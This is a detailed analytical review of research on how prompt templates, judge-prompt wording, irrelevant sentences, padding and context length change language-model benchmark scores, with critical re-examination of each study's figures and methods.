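Answers that a script can read can still lose points for their wording. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Gemma-3 models followed the requested format almost perfectly when extracting answers from a text, yet lost many points because their wordy answers didn't match the reference. In *ABCD*, about 98% of most models' outputs had the intended format, so a clear request and a script that expects the same format can prevent most unreadable answers.

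### Scoring with a judge model

Hua and colleagues replaced the usual scoring with a language model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and used it to check whether the response matched the reference answer. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark.

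On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation. It probably means 1.7.)

They also measured how well the templates agreed on how to rank the models, using the average Spearman correlation between pairs of templates. A correlation of 1 means that two templates give the same ranking.

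| Benchmark | Usual scoring, four open models | Judge, same four | Judge, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The improvement is large, but the last column makes it look larger than it is. Adding three commercial models raises the correlation because they are mostly much stronger than the others and stay at the top under every template. Among the four open models on GPQA Diamond, the correlation is only 0.50. For comparison, swapping first place with second and third with fourth would give 0.6, so the ranking of these models still depends a good deal on the template.

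The two methods also score different things on multiple-choice questions: the usual method ranks the options by probability, while the judge scores the model's written answer. One template includes an instruction to write "I have chosen option" before the choice. If the scorer compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D right after that prompt, it does so when the model is about to write "I". This may be why Gemma's worst score was 25%, the same as guessing among four options. The experiment therefore shows that option probabilities can be a poor guide to a model's written answer, which is a somewhat different problem from a script misreading that answer.

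Open-ended questions make a cleaner comparison because both methods score written answers. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual method counts the words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference is "50 years". Using the judge instead raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, according to the paper's table (the text gives 0.40 for the lower figure). For MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual script simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The correlation was 0.96 with either the script or the judge, so a careful script can evidently do as well as a judge.

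The effect also appears in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%. Sclar and colleagues found many of their largest spreads in Llama-2 models, though they didn't use the chat version.

#### Stable averages, changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were either all right or all wrong on 73% of questions overall, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Hua and colleagues take the overall figure as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

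The same figure means that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Gemma's correctness varied on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but its average score hardly moved because gains and losses canceled out. Sadrieh's index is meant to catch such cases. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between reruns, especially on MATH, where long solutions give rounding errors more chances to change the answer. The experiment didn't repeat runs of any one template, so it can't show how much of the variation this explains.

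### The judge's own prompt

A judge is a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may also depend on wording. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results for most models. But the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 2.0 points with Gemini judging itself. They didn't reword the judge's instructions.

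Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of judge prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used five models as judges on six families of judging task and 12 datasets. Some tasks called for a yes or no, such as whether a reply in a conversation is understandable, and others for a rating, such as how correct an answer is from 1 to 5. Each judge prompt had five wordings, the original and four written by Claude 3 Opus, which made 825 experimental conditions in total.

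Their main statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same item that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. Five runs of an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Ten human annotators working from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. With reworded prompts, the judges averaged 0.40 in the paper's table of results, although its text gives 0.24. Both averages are below 0.61, the paper's minimum acceptable level.

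Agreement was highest (0.69) on whether an answer followed from the evidence. It was 0.47 on correctness and 0.28 on the overall quality of open-ended replies.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Kappa in this form treats a 4 and a 5 on the same answer as a complete disagreement. The wordings also aren't always equivalent. One prompt uses "understandable" where its paraphrase uses "clear and easy to comprehend", and a clumsy reply could easily meet the first standard but not the second. Annotators who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Still, people given the same set of wordings agreed much better than the models did, so differences in meaning can't fully explain the models' disagreement.

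Rewording the judge prompt also changed the ranking of the evaluated models. When the judge scored the correctness of answers to reading questions, a model's position changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third of four. On one set of conversations, the ranking never changed. Each of these rankings used only 100 answers, so a few different verdicts could reorder models with similar scores.

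#### Taking a vote over several wordings

As a remedy, *Prompt Lottery* asks the judge in all five wordings and accepts a verdict only if more than half agree. The correlation with human scores was then 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for a plain average of the five scores.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the vote scores an item only when more than half of the wordings agree, which happened on only 59% of the items with rating scales. The vote seems to do better partly because it skips the harder items. When the researchers used the average for the skipped items, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, higher than the plain average on only one dataset. They also didn't compare five wordings with five repetitions of one wording, and they acknowledge that repeated judging may account for some of the gain.

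To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the original wording is enough. They calculate that this lowers the average number of calls from 5 to 1.99, assuming that 69% of all items need only one call. But 69% is the classifier's success rate on items where the original wording agrees with the vote, which make up just 44% of the items with rating scales. On the rest, it correctly predicts that more wordings are needed 85% of the time. Together, these figures give an average of about 3 calls, so the saving is closer to 40% than to the paper's 60%.

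#### Subtracting the judge's own noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, estimate the effect of wording more carefully. They gave 25 judges a total of 880 items with two wordings each, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and repeated each wording unchanged. Their measure is

ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

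The paper leaves out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because rewording could not lower such a judge's agreement much further. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for the fact that models from the same company tend to behave alike, only the effects on coherence and truth were clearly above the 2 points that the paper treats as practically meaningful.

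Raw agreement is higher than kappa, so the contrast with *Prompt Lottery* is smaller than it looks. But the two studies differ on rating scales. In *JudgeSense*, wording mattered most for the one task with a scale, whereas in *Prompt Lottery*, average kappa was lower for yes-or-no verdicts than for ratings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared each pair of responses 20 times with each of two prompts, and the response that won most often changed between prompts in 5 of 20 cases.

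Checking a short answer against a reference is easier than any of these tasks. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge and the students agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.98 or more), so the results on judge prompts give little reason to doubt its findings on those benchmarks. Its findings on NarrativeQA are less certain, because the kappa between the judge and the students was only 0.67, and the students agreed with one another only slightly more (0.69).

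### What a lenient judge may hide

A judge that accepts too many wrong answers makes prompts look more alike than they are. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is a, the measured score is

a + f(1 − a)

and the measured gap between two prompts is only (1 − f) times the true gap. With f at one half, true accuracies of 80% and 60% become 90% and 80%, so half of the sensitivity disappears. A lower spread is therefore no proof of better scoring unless people have also checked the verdicts, as the students did for Hua and colleagues.

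A judge may also pass answers with formatting errors that matter in use. In an example from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a prompt asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, under the key "answer". After a change in the prompt's vocabulary, the model gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but under the key "My answer is". A judge that checks only the diagnosis would pass this output, but a program that looks for "answer" would find nothing.

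With a reordered prompt, the model instead diagnosed pulmonary edema, a different illness. Better scoring could not make that answer right. This is only one example, though, and most of the study's measurements are of similarity between texts.

### Rewordings that change a diagnosis

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here that wording changes the substance of answers. GPT-4o-mini reworded each of 200 medical questions in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or putting clinical terms into everyday language. The researchers kept a version only if at least two of three specialized models classified it and the original as implying each other. After further checks by two judge models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 versions remained.

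Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Every prompt used the same template, listed the same options in the same order, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers took whichever letter from A to E had the highest probability as the model's answer. Hua and colleagues criticize this method, but their objection is weaker when the template never changes. The models wrote no text that a script could misread, and the method involves no random sampling.

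Depending on the model and dataset, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the chosen option. On 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. Turning the question around and using everyday language tended to have the largest effects, while abbreviations and the passive voice mattered less.

The main runs used compressed models, which explains a little of this variation. Alkaeed and colleagues retested eight models at full precision, and the share of questions that a model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly ranged from 12% to 32%. That share fell from 20% to 12% for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset but rose for a few others. All of these models are small and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to larger models that reason first.

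### Which sensitivity survives better scoring

Better scoring removes most of the very large swings in average accuracy, at least for instruction-tuned models answering questions with short, definite answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, when the judge scored the answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 templates was about 1 point or less for six of the seven models.

Scoring explains much less of the change in individual answers. Answers changed on about a quarter of the questions that the students checked and nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, and the clinical study found changes even though it had no written answers to misread. Rankings of similar models on hard questions also remain unreliable. Ratings on a scale can be unstable too, even from recent models. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18 points of agreement on coherence, but only 3 on factual truth.

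It's harder to say how much of the reordering that Mizrahi and colleagues found would remain, because the later work used other models and tasks. The same goes for GPT-4o's 46-point spread across delimiters in Su and colleagues' experiment, which relied on answers extracted from generated text. The share of unreadable answers under each delimiter would show whether GPT-4o chose different options or only wrote them differently.

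## Adding irrelevant sentences and padding to reasoning problems

Adding a sentence to a question also makes it longer, unlike rewording it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems and called the resulting test GSM-IC.

In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap for 8 dollars that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is 48 dollars. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbor, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. Under one prompting method, the model's solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months and gave an answer of 960 dollars. Under another, the model answered 96, which is 8 times 12 and doesn't involve the 10.

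Shi and colleagues used templates to add an irrelevant sentence to 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems. They varied the sentence's topic, the names in it and the size of its number. This produced 58,052 problems, and they tested a random 4,000. The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. For the last two columns, the model answered each problem 20 times with some randomness, and only its most common answer counted.

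| Prompting method | Bare | Added sentence | Bare, vote of 20 | Added sentence, vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration solved step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 96.0% | 88.1% |
| Demonstration split into subproblems | 94.0% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Demonstration solved with a Python program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 91.0% | 74.6% |
| No demonstration, only a request to think step by step | 44.0% | 29.0% | 76.0% | 64.3% |

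Without the vote, adding one irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 15 to 29 points. For a second model, text-davinci-003, accuracy fell 12 points with the step-by-step demonstration and 5 with the subproblems.

Voting was the most effective remedy, but it takes 20 answers per problem. Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" takes less computation and raised the step-by-step score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Putting an irrelevant sentence into the demonstration instead raised it to 76.8%. The added instruction also told the model to solve grade school math problems, but Shi and colleagues report that this part alone made no significant difference.

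The way Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems probably exaggerates the loss. They kept only problems that at least one of the prompting methods could solve. The step-by-step method solved 95% of these, compared with about 60% of a larger GSM8K sample. It must have barely solved some of them, so almost any change to the prompt would have turned a few of those successes into errors. Shi and colleagues could have measured how many by also testing a harmless rewrite of each problem.

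The experiment does show that content matters. With the step-by-step demonstration, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence fit the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it didn't. Both conditions add one sentence, so the presence of an extra sentence can't explain the almost 18-point gap, although the sentences weren't matched for token count. It mattered less whether the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem (68.3% if it did, 76.6% if not), and the size of the number in the sentence had an even smaller effect.

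But even the off-topic sentences left accuracy about 14 points below the bare score. This remaining loss could come from distraction, the longer prompt, the greater distance between the question and its numbers, or the choice of problems, and GSM-IC can't separate these. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor, GSM-DC, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They built its problems from graphs of quantities, so they could control exactly how many irrelevant quantities to insert. They found that the insertions affected both the model's choice of reasoning steps and its arithmetic. But each inserted quantity also lengthens the prompt, so GSM-DC doesn't fully separate the possible causes either.

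### Padding a question to 3,000 tokens

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tried to isolate length by keeping the evidence fixed and varying only the text around it. They wrote 100 true-or-false questions for each of three tasks, and every answer depends on two facts. In the first task, the model reads comparisons between people, for example that A is younger than B and B is younger than C, and has to decide whether A is younger than C. In the second, it reads which room a person is in and a description of that room, such as what kind of floor it has, and has to decide whether the person is in a room with that kind of floor. In the third, it has to decide whether a statement follows from two facts and a rule such as "If X is big and X is good then X is tall".

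GPT-4 expanded each fact into a paragraph of roughly 125 tokens without adding information, so a question with just its two key paragraphs came to about 250 tokens. The researchers then added padding to reach about 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. They tested five models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Average accuracy fell from 92% at about 250 tokens to 68% at about 3,000. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' margin over guessing fell from 42 percentage points to 18.

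Part of this loss reflects changes in how models answered longer prompts: some more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong, and some favored "false" over "true".

The researchers used three kinds of padding:

| Padding | Where it comes from | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The two key paragraphs, repeated in turn | No searching, because the evidence is everywhere |
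| Similar text | Paragraphs from other questions in the same task, with no people or things in common | Finding the evidence among paragraphs that look like it |
| Book text | A continuous passage from a collection of books | Finding the evidence in unrelated prose |

Comparing prompts padded with copies to the unpadded prompt shows the effect of extra tokens when the model doesn't have to search for the relevant text. Comparing copies with the other two kinds of padding at the same length shows the added effect of irrelevant text, and comparing similar text with book text shows whether the padding's similarity to the problem matters.

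Accuracy fell as prompts got longer, even when the padding was copies of the key paragraphs. This happened with all the models according to the paper's text, but only with some according to a figure caption. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with copies than with irrelevant text. The drop with copies is the study's best evidence that length can reduce accuracy without distraction. But a 3,000-token prompt padded this way contains each key paragraph about twelve times, so prompts also get stranger as they get longer, which may explain some of the drop.

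For most models, padding with book text lowered accuracy more than padding with similar text, although Levy and colleagues had expected book text to be easier to ignore. One possible reason is that the prompts for two of the three tasks introduce the padded text as "facts", a label that fits more paragraphs of the same kind reasonably well but not a page from a novel.

The position of the evidence also mattered. When the two key paragraphs were adjacent, accuracy dropped markedly beyond 500 tokens whether they came first, in the middle or last. Accuracy was often highest when they came last, and some models did worst when the paragraphs were in the middle, a pattern that *Lost in the Middle* had made well known in 2023 using questions about a set of documents. For most models, accuracy was lower still when padding separated the two paragraphs.

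When padding separates the key paragraphs, lengthening the prompt also widens the gap between them. If a third of the padding falls between them on average, the gap is about 80 tokens in a 500-token prompt and 900 in a 3,000-token one. The cleanest test of length puts the key paragraphs last, and accuracy still fell as padding was added, even though this changed neither the distance between them nor their distance from the end of the prompt.

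Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally raised accuracy, but the benefit grew with prompt length only for GPT-4. As the prompts grew, models more often left a key fact out of their reasoning or gave the answer before the reasoning, and wrong answers were more common in both cases. The models predicted the next word of the same texts more accurately as the texts grew longer, so they hadn't become worse at processing text in general.

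Newer models can handle these questions. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 trained for reasoning scored 97.7% and 97.9% at 3,000 tokens, and the position of the key information didn't affect their accuracy.

### Burying the question among other questions

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on much longer prompts. They placed a GSM8K problem at the end or in the middle of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, or Wikipedia and news prose. They moved the whole problem, so the prompt in the middle condition ends with more filler, whereas Levy and colleagues moved only the evidence and always ended the prompt with the question or an instruction to answer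 it.

The table shows results at 64,000 tokens for the five models tested with all three fillers. Each cell gives accuracy with the problem at the end, then in the middle.

| Model | Bare | Worked solutions | Questions only | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 92% | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 100% | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96% | 90% → 56% | 82% → 34% | 86% → 72% |
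| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92% | 98% → 92% | 96% → 60% | 98% → 96% |

When tens of thousands of tokens of filler came before the problem, four of the five models stayed within 6 points of their score without filler, whichever filler was used. Only GLM-4.7-FlashX lost more. So for these models and this type of problem, the length effect is close to zero when all the filler comes first.

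Position alone didn't hurt most models much either. With neutral prose around the problem, three of the five models did as well when the problem was in the middle as when it was at the end. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points, which could be chance with only 50 problems per condition. Qwen's loss was real, averaging 4 points at 8,000 tokens and about 30 at the two longer lengths over two random seeds.

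The largest losses occurred only when the problem was in the middle of the prompt and the filler resembled it. The models may have been solving the wrong problem, since even a careful human reader would need some sign of which one to answer in a prompt full of unanswered arithmetic problems. With worked solutions as filler at 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer Qwen gave when the problem was in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem. Across the five models, 76% of errors matched the answer to some filler problem when the problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. DeepSeek's errors rarely matched a filler answer, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

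Zhang and colleagues also repeated the target problem in 8,000-token prompts. Putting two copies in the middle of unanswered questions raised MiMo-v2-Flash's score from 22% to 70% and Kimi k2.5's from 40% to 92%. The second copy was hardly any closer to the end, but it made the target stand out, so these models probably had trouble telling which problem to answer. With one copy in the middle and one at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their results for the end position. The researchers call this consistent with a positional explanation, but both kinds of prompt end with the target problem, so a good score was likely on almost any explanation. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully distinguish sensitivity to position from interference by the other questions.

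The abstract's claim that losses grow with length in vulnerable models mostly holds with worked solutions, but less well with unanswered questions. With unanswered questions, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 76 points at 8,000 tokens, 20 at 32,000 and 94 at 64,000, while Kimi k2.5's loss shrank from 54 to 42 to 36 over the same lengths. The samples are also small, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76% with one random seed and 90% with another in the same condition.

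The four most recent models in the study handled worked solutions much better. At the longest length, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 did about as well in the middle as at the end, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. With unanswered questions, all four models still lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and length. Nobody tested them with neutral prose, so it is unknown how much of this loss comes from position alone.

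Putting the target problem last doesn't always prevent scores from falling. On ARC-Challenge, unanswered questions placed before the target problem lowered the scores of the three models tested by 28 to 46 points from the bare condition. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to confusion between multiple-choice questions in the same format.

Similar text was the most harmful filler in *Positional Failures* but did less harm than book text in *Same Task, More Tokens*. The two papers tested different models, but the similar text also differed. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, the similar paragraphs look like evidence but contain no competing question and mention none of the people in the original problem, whereas the similar filler in *Positional Failures* consists entirely of competing questions.

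Related text can even help. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top guesses for the next word were "love" and "football". When the prompt was preceded by a sentence stating that Russia's primary language is Russian, the top guess became "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't contain the answer, but it makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language. Irrelevant sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in every model tested except an instruction-tuned Llama.

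### How much text it takes

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause of this fall in five open models that have had no instruction tuning. Most of their prompts are short factual ones such as "The capital of Germany is". In the paper's running example, different prefixes change the logit of "Berlin" as follows:

| Prefix | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
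| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The researchers tested irrelevant prefixes of 1, 12, 50, 100 and 300 tokens. The correct answer's logit stopped falling at about 50 tokens. If this result holds for other tasks, the first few sentences cause much of the harm, and a study that starts at 8,000 tokens wouldn't show how that harm builds up. However, the longer prefixes also contained different types of text, going from single words to sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of token count.

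The other candidates' logits may fall too, so the appendix also reports the right answer's lead over the highest logit among them. The table shows how the right answer's logit and this lead change with short sentences and with paragraphs of about 100 tokens.

| Model | Logit, sentence | Logit, paragraph | Lead, sentence | Lead, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −1.88 | −0.28 | −1.20 |
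| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −1.57 | −0.11 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | −0.48 | +0.33 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.53 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −1.72 | −0.32 | −1.26 |

For Llama, a short sentence lowered the logit by 1.45 but its lead over the best rival by only 0.28, so the rival's logit fell by most of the same amount. Longer paragraphs reduced the lead more than four times as much as the short sentence did. The logit leveled off near 50 tokens, but the lead, which determines the answer, may well keep shrinking after that. Unlike Llama, Qwen did better with short irrelevant sentences.

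Putting the irrelevant text after the query or in the middle of it lowered the logit about as much as putting it in front. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on content and not on absolute position, but their length-matched control complicates the claim about content.

This control concerns attention heads, the many small units that each carry out attention separately within a model. For each head h, the researchers computed a score:

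s(h) = average over prompts of a × max(0, D(bare) − D(irrelevant))

Here a is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant prefix, and D is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit. A head scores high if it attends to the prefix and also adds less to the right answer's logit than it does without the prefix. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. These heads promote words related to the prefix, such as "Computers". They add less to the logit of "Berlin" mainly because they contribute less from the query itself, and the prefix doesn't directly lower that logit.

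Kukreja and colleagues also compared the irrelevant prefixes with neutral filler of the same token count. The heads still promoted the prefix's words more, so this promotion is largely an effect of content. But much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared, which means that much of the lost support in these heads is an effect of length.

The intrusion heads explain only part of the drop in the logit. Replacing the outputs of 20 such heads with their outputs from the bare prompt reversed about a quarter of the drop in Llama and a fifth in Mistral. In GPT-2 XL, it reversed 93% of the drop for short prefixes but only 32% for long ones.

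As a remedy, the researchers blocked about ten attention heads per model from attending to the added context. On GSM-IC with step-by-step reasoning, the irrelevant sentence had lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64% to 47%. Blocking the heads raised accuracy to 51% and 59%, respectively. Across four tasks, it recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy, or about 52% if one task's figure is taken from the appendix, which compares all the remedies under the same conditions. Yet blocking ten heads in Llama raised the right answer's logit by only about 0.01 on the factual prompts used to find the heads. The method also requires knowing which part of the prompt is context, and on prompts that mixed useful and irrelevant text, blocking all of it made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

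One of the four tasks, HotpotQA, asks questions that require two supporting passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 68% correctly with only those passages, 70% with two irrelevant paragraphs added, 44% with four and 18% with eight. Blocking the heads raised the score with eight paragraphs to 47%. Blocking didn't remove the added tokens or change the question's position, so the shift in position can't by itself explain the part of the loss that blocking recovered. Attention to the irrelevant paragraphs must have contributed. The downstream tasks had no length-matched control, so it is unknown whether neutral filler would have drawn the same attention and lowered the score as much. Experiments with whitespace and masked filler come closer to separating these causes.

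## Whether length alone lowers accuracy

The decline in accuracy as prompts grow is now called "context rot", after *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. In it, Hong, Troynikov and Huber hid one sentence in a long text and asked 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, a question that only this sentence answered. Accuracy fell as they added more surrounding text while keeping the sentence and question the same. They concluded that input size was the main cause. But they had written each hidden sentence to blend in with the main themes of the surrounding text, so longer prompts also contained more material that resembled the hidden sentence.

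Two later papers try to separate these causes and reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra tokens hurt performance even when the model can't attend to them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that thousands of neutral tokens barely hurt performance when a model only has to look something up, and that the main harm comes from text that competes with the evidence. Both papers use masked filler, which the model can't attend to but which still counts toward the position numbers of later tokens.

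### From essays to masked filler

Du and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question and put the filler in between:

[evidence] [filler] [question]

The experiments used four tasks. In VarSum, the simplest, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. In GSM8K, the evidence is the math problem and worked reasoning steps. In HumanEval, it is the definition of the function the model has to write. In MMLU, it is the problem, and only the answer options come after the filler. For example, the problem about Ana's library loan would come first, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the four possible due dates.

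A model could fail on such a prompt because it can't find the evidence. To check this, the researchers asked the models in a separate run to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler. Yet its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

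Copying was sometimes less reliable. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral-7B's rate of exact copies on MMLU had fallen from 97% to 69%. But much of the loss in accuracy appeared at shorter lengths. At 7,500 tokens, Llama's accuracy on VarSum had fallen by 59 points, while its rate of exact copies had fallen by only 8 points.

The copying test shows that a model can find the evidence when told to copy it, but not that it does so when told only to answer, and in the MMLU prompt the model is told to give the option number right away. In one of the paper's examples, however, a model failed after retrieving the evidence. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, it wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and so couldn't determine x3, which is x2 plus 46.

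The essays might still have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace and then with masked filler. In another version, they put the whitespace before the evidence to keep the evidence and the question together. The table shows how many points accuracy changed with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

| Model and task | Bare | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked between | Whitespace before |
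|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66–68% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64–71% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
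| Mistral, HumanEval | 35% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

The argument depends mainly on the masked column, where both models could attend only to the problem and the options. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 41.7% and Mistral's from 53.8% to 42.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost more than half of its margin over guessing.

Llama lost more accuracy with masked filler than with visible whitespace on all four tasks, though only slightly more on VarSum and MMLU. If distraction were the main problem, masking the filler should have helped. Du and colleagues take the masked losses as evidence that length lowers accuracy even without distraction. The losses could also mean that masking itself lowers accuracy.

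Moving the evidence next to the question reduced the loss in seven of the eight rows, so the distance between them probably accounts for part of it. The abstract describes the drop as similar after this move. That fits Llama on MMLU, which lost 19.4 points with the evidence moved and 20.2 without, but not Llama on VarSum, which lost 20 and 48.

Du and colleagues ran every experiment once, and some of the figures are uncertain. Mistral's GSM8K score on the bare prompt varies from 64.2% to 70.6% between experiments, although the prompt should be the same in each. Its scores with whitespace between the evidence and the question are all even whole percentages, as they would be with only 50 problems, so the 30-point loss with whitespace may be based on a small sample.

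Closed models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Both got every VarSum problem right at every length. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 3.1 points is a matter of five programs. Gemini was also 11 points down on HumanEval with 7,500 tokens of whitespace but only 2.5 down with 15,000, which is hard to explain by length. (The paper's table also covers a Claude model, but its rows for VarSum and HumanEval are identical and the text names a different version, so those figures are best ignored.)

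Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. On two sets of document questions, GPT-4o gained between 0 and 4 points. These gains can't settle the dispute, because deleting the filler removes its content along with its length. The remedy also raised Mistral's score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to delete, so part of the gain must come from something other than a shorter prompt.

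### Masked and visible filler in the same positions

Liu's main task is much simpler. The prompt contains a sentence that gives the secret code of some object, for instance that the code of the river is 4821, and it ends by asking for that code. The sentence can be anywhere in the prompt. For each trial, Liu built four versions with the same sentence and the same final question:

| Condition | What surrounds the evidence |
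|---|---|
| Short | Nothing |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Sentences of the same form that give codes for objects drawn from a list of 51 |
| Masked | Filler hidden from attention, with the position numbers preserved |

The last three have the same length, and the evidence sits in the same position in each. Besides accuracy, Liu measured the probability p that the model gave to the correct code, and defined the loss in a condition as

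Δ = log(p in the short condition / p in that condition)

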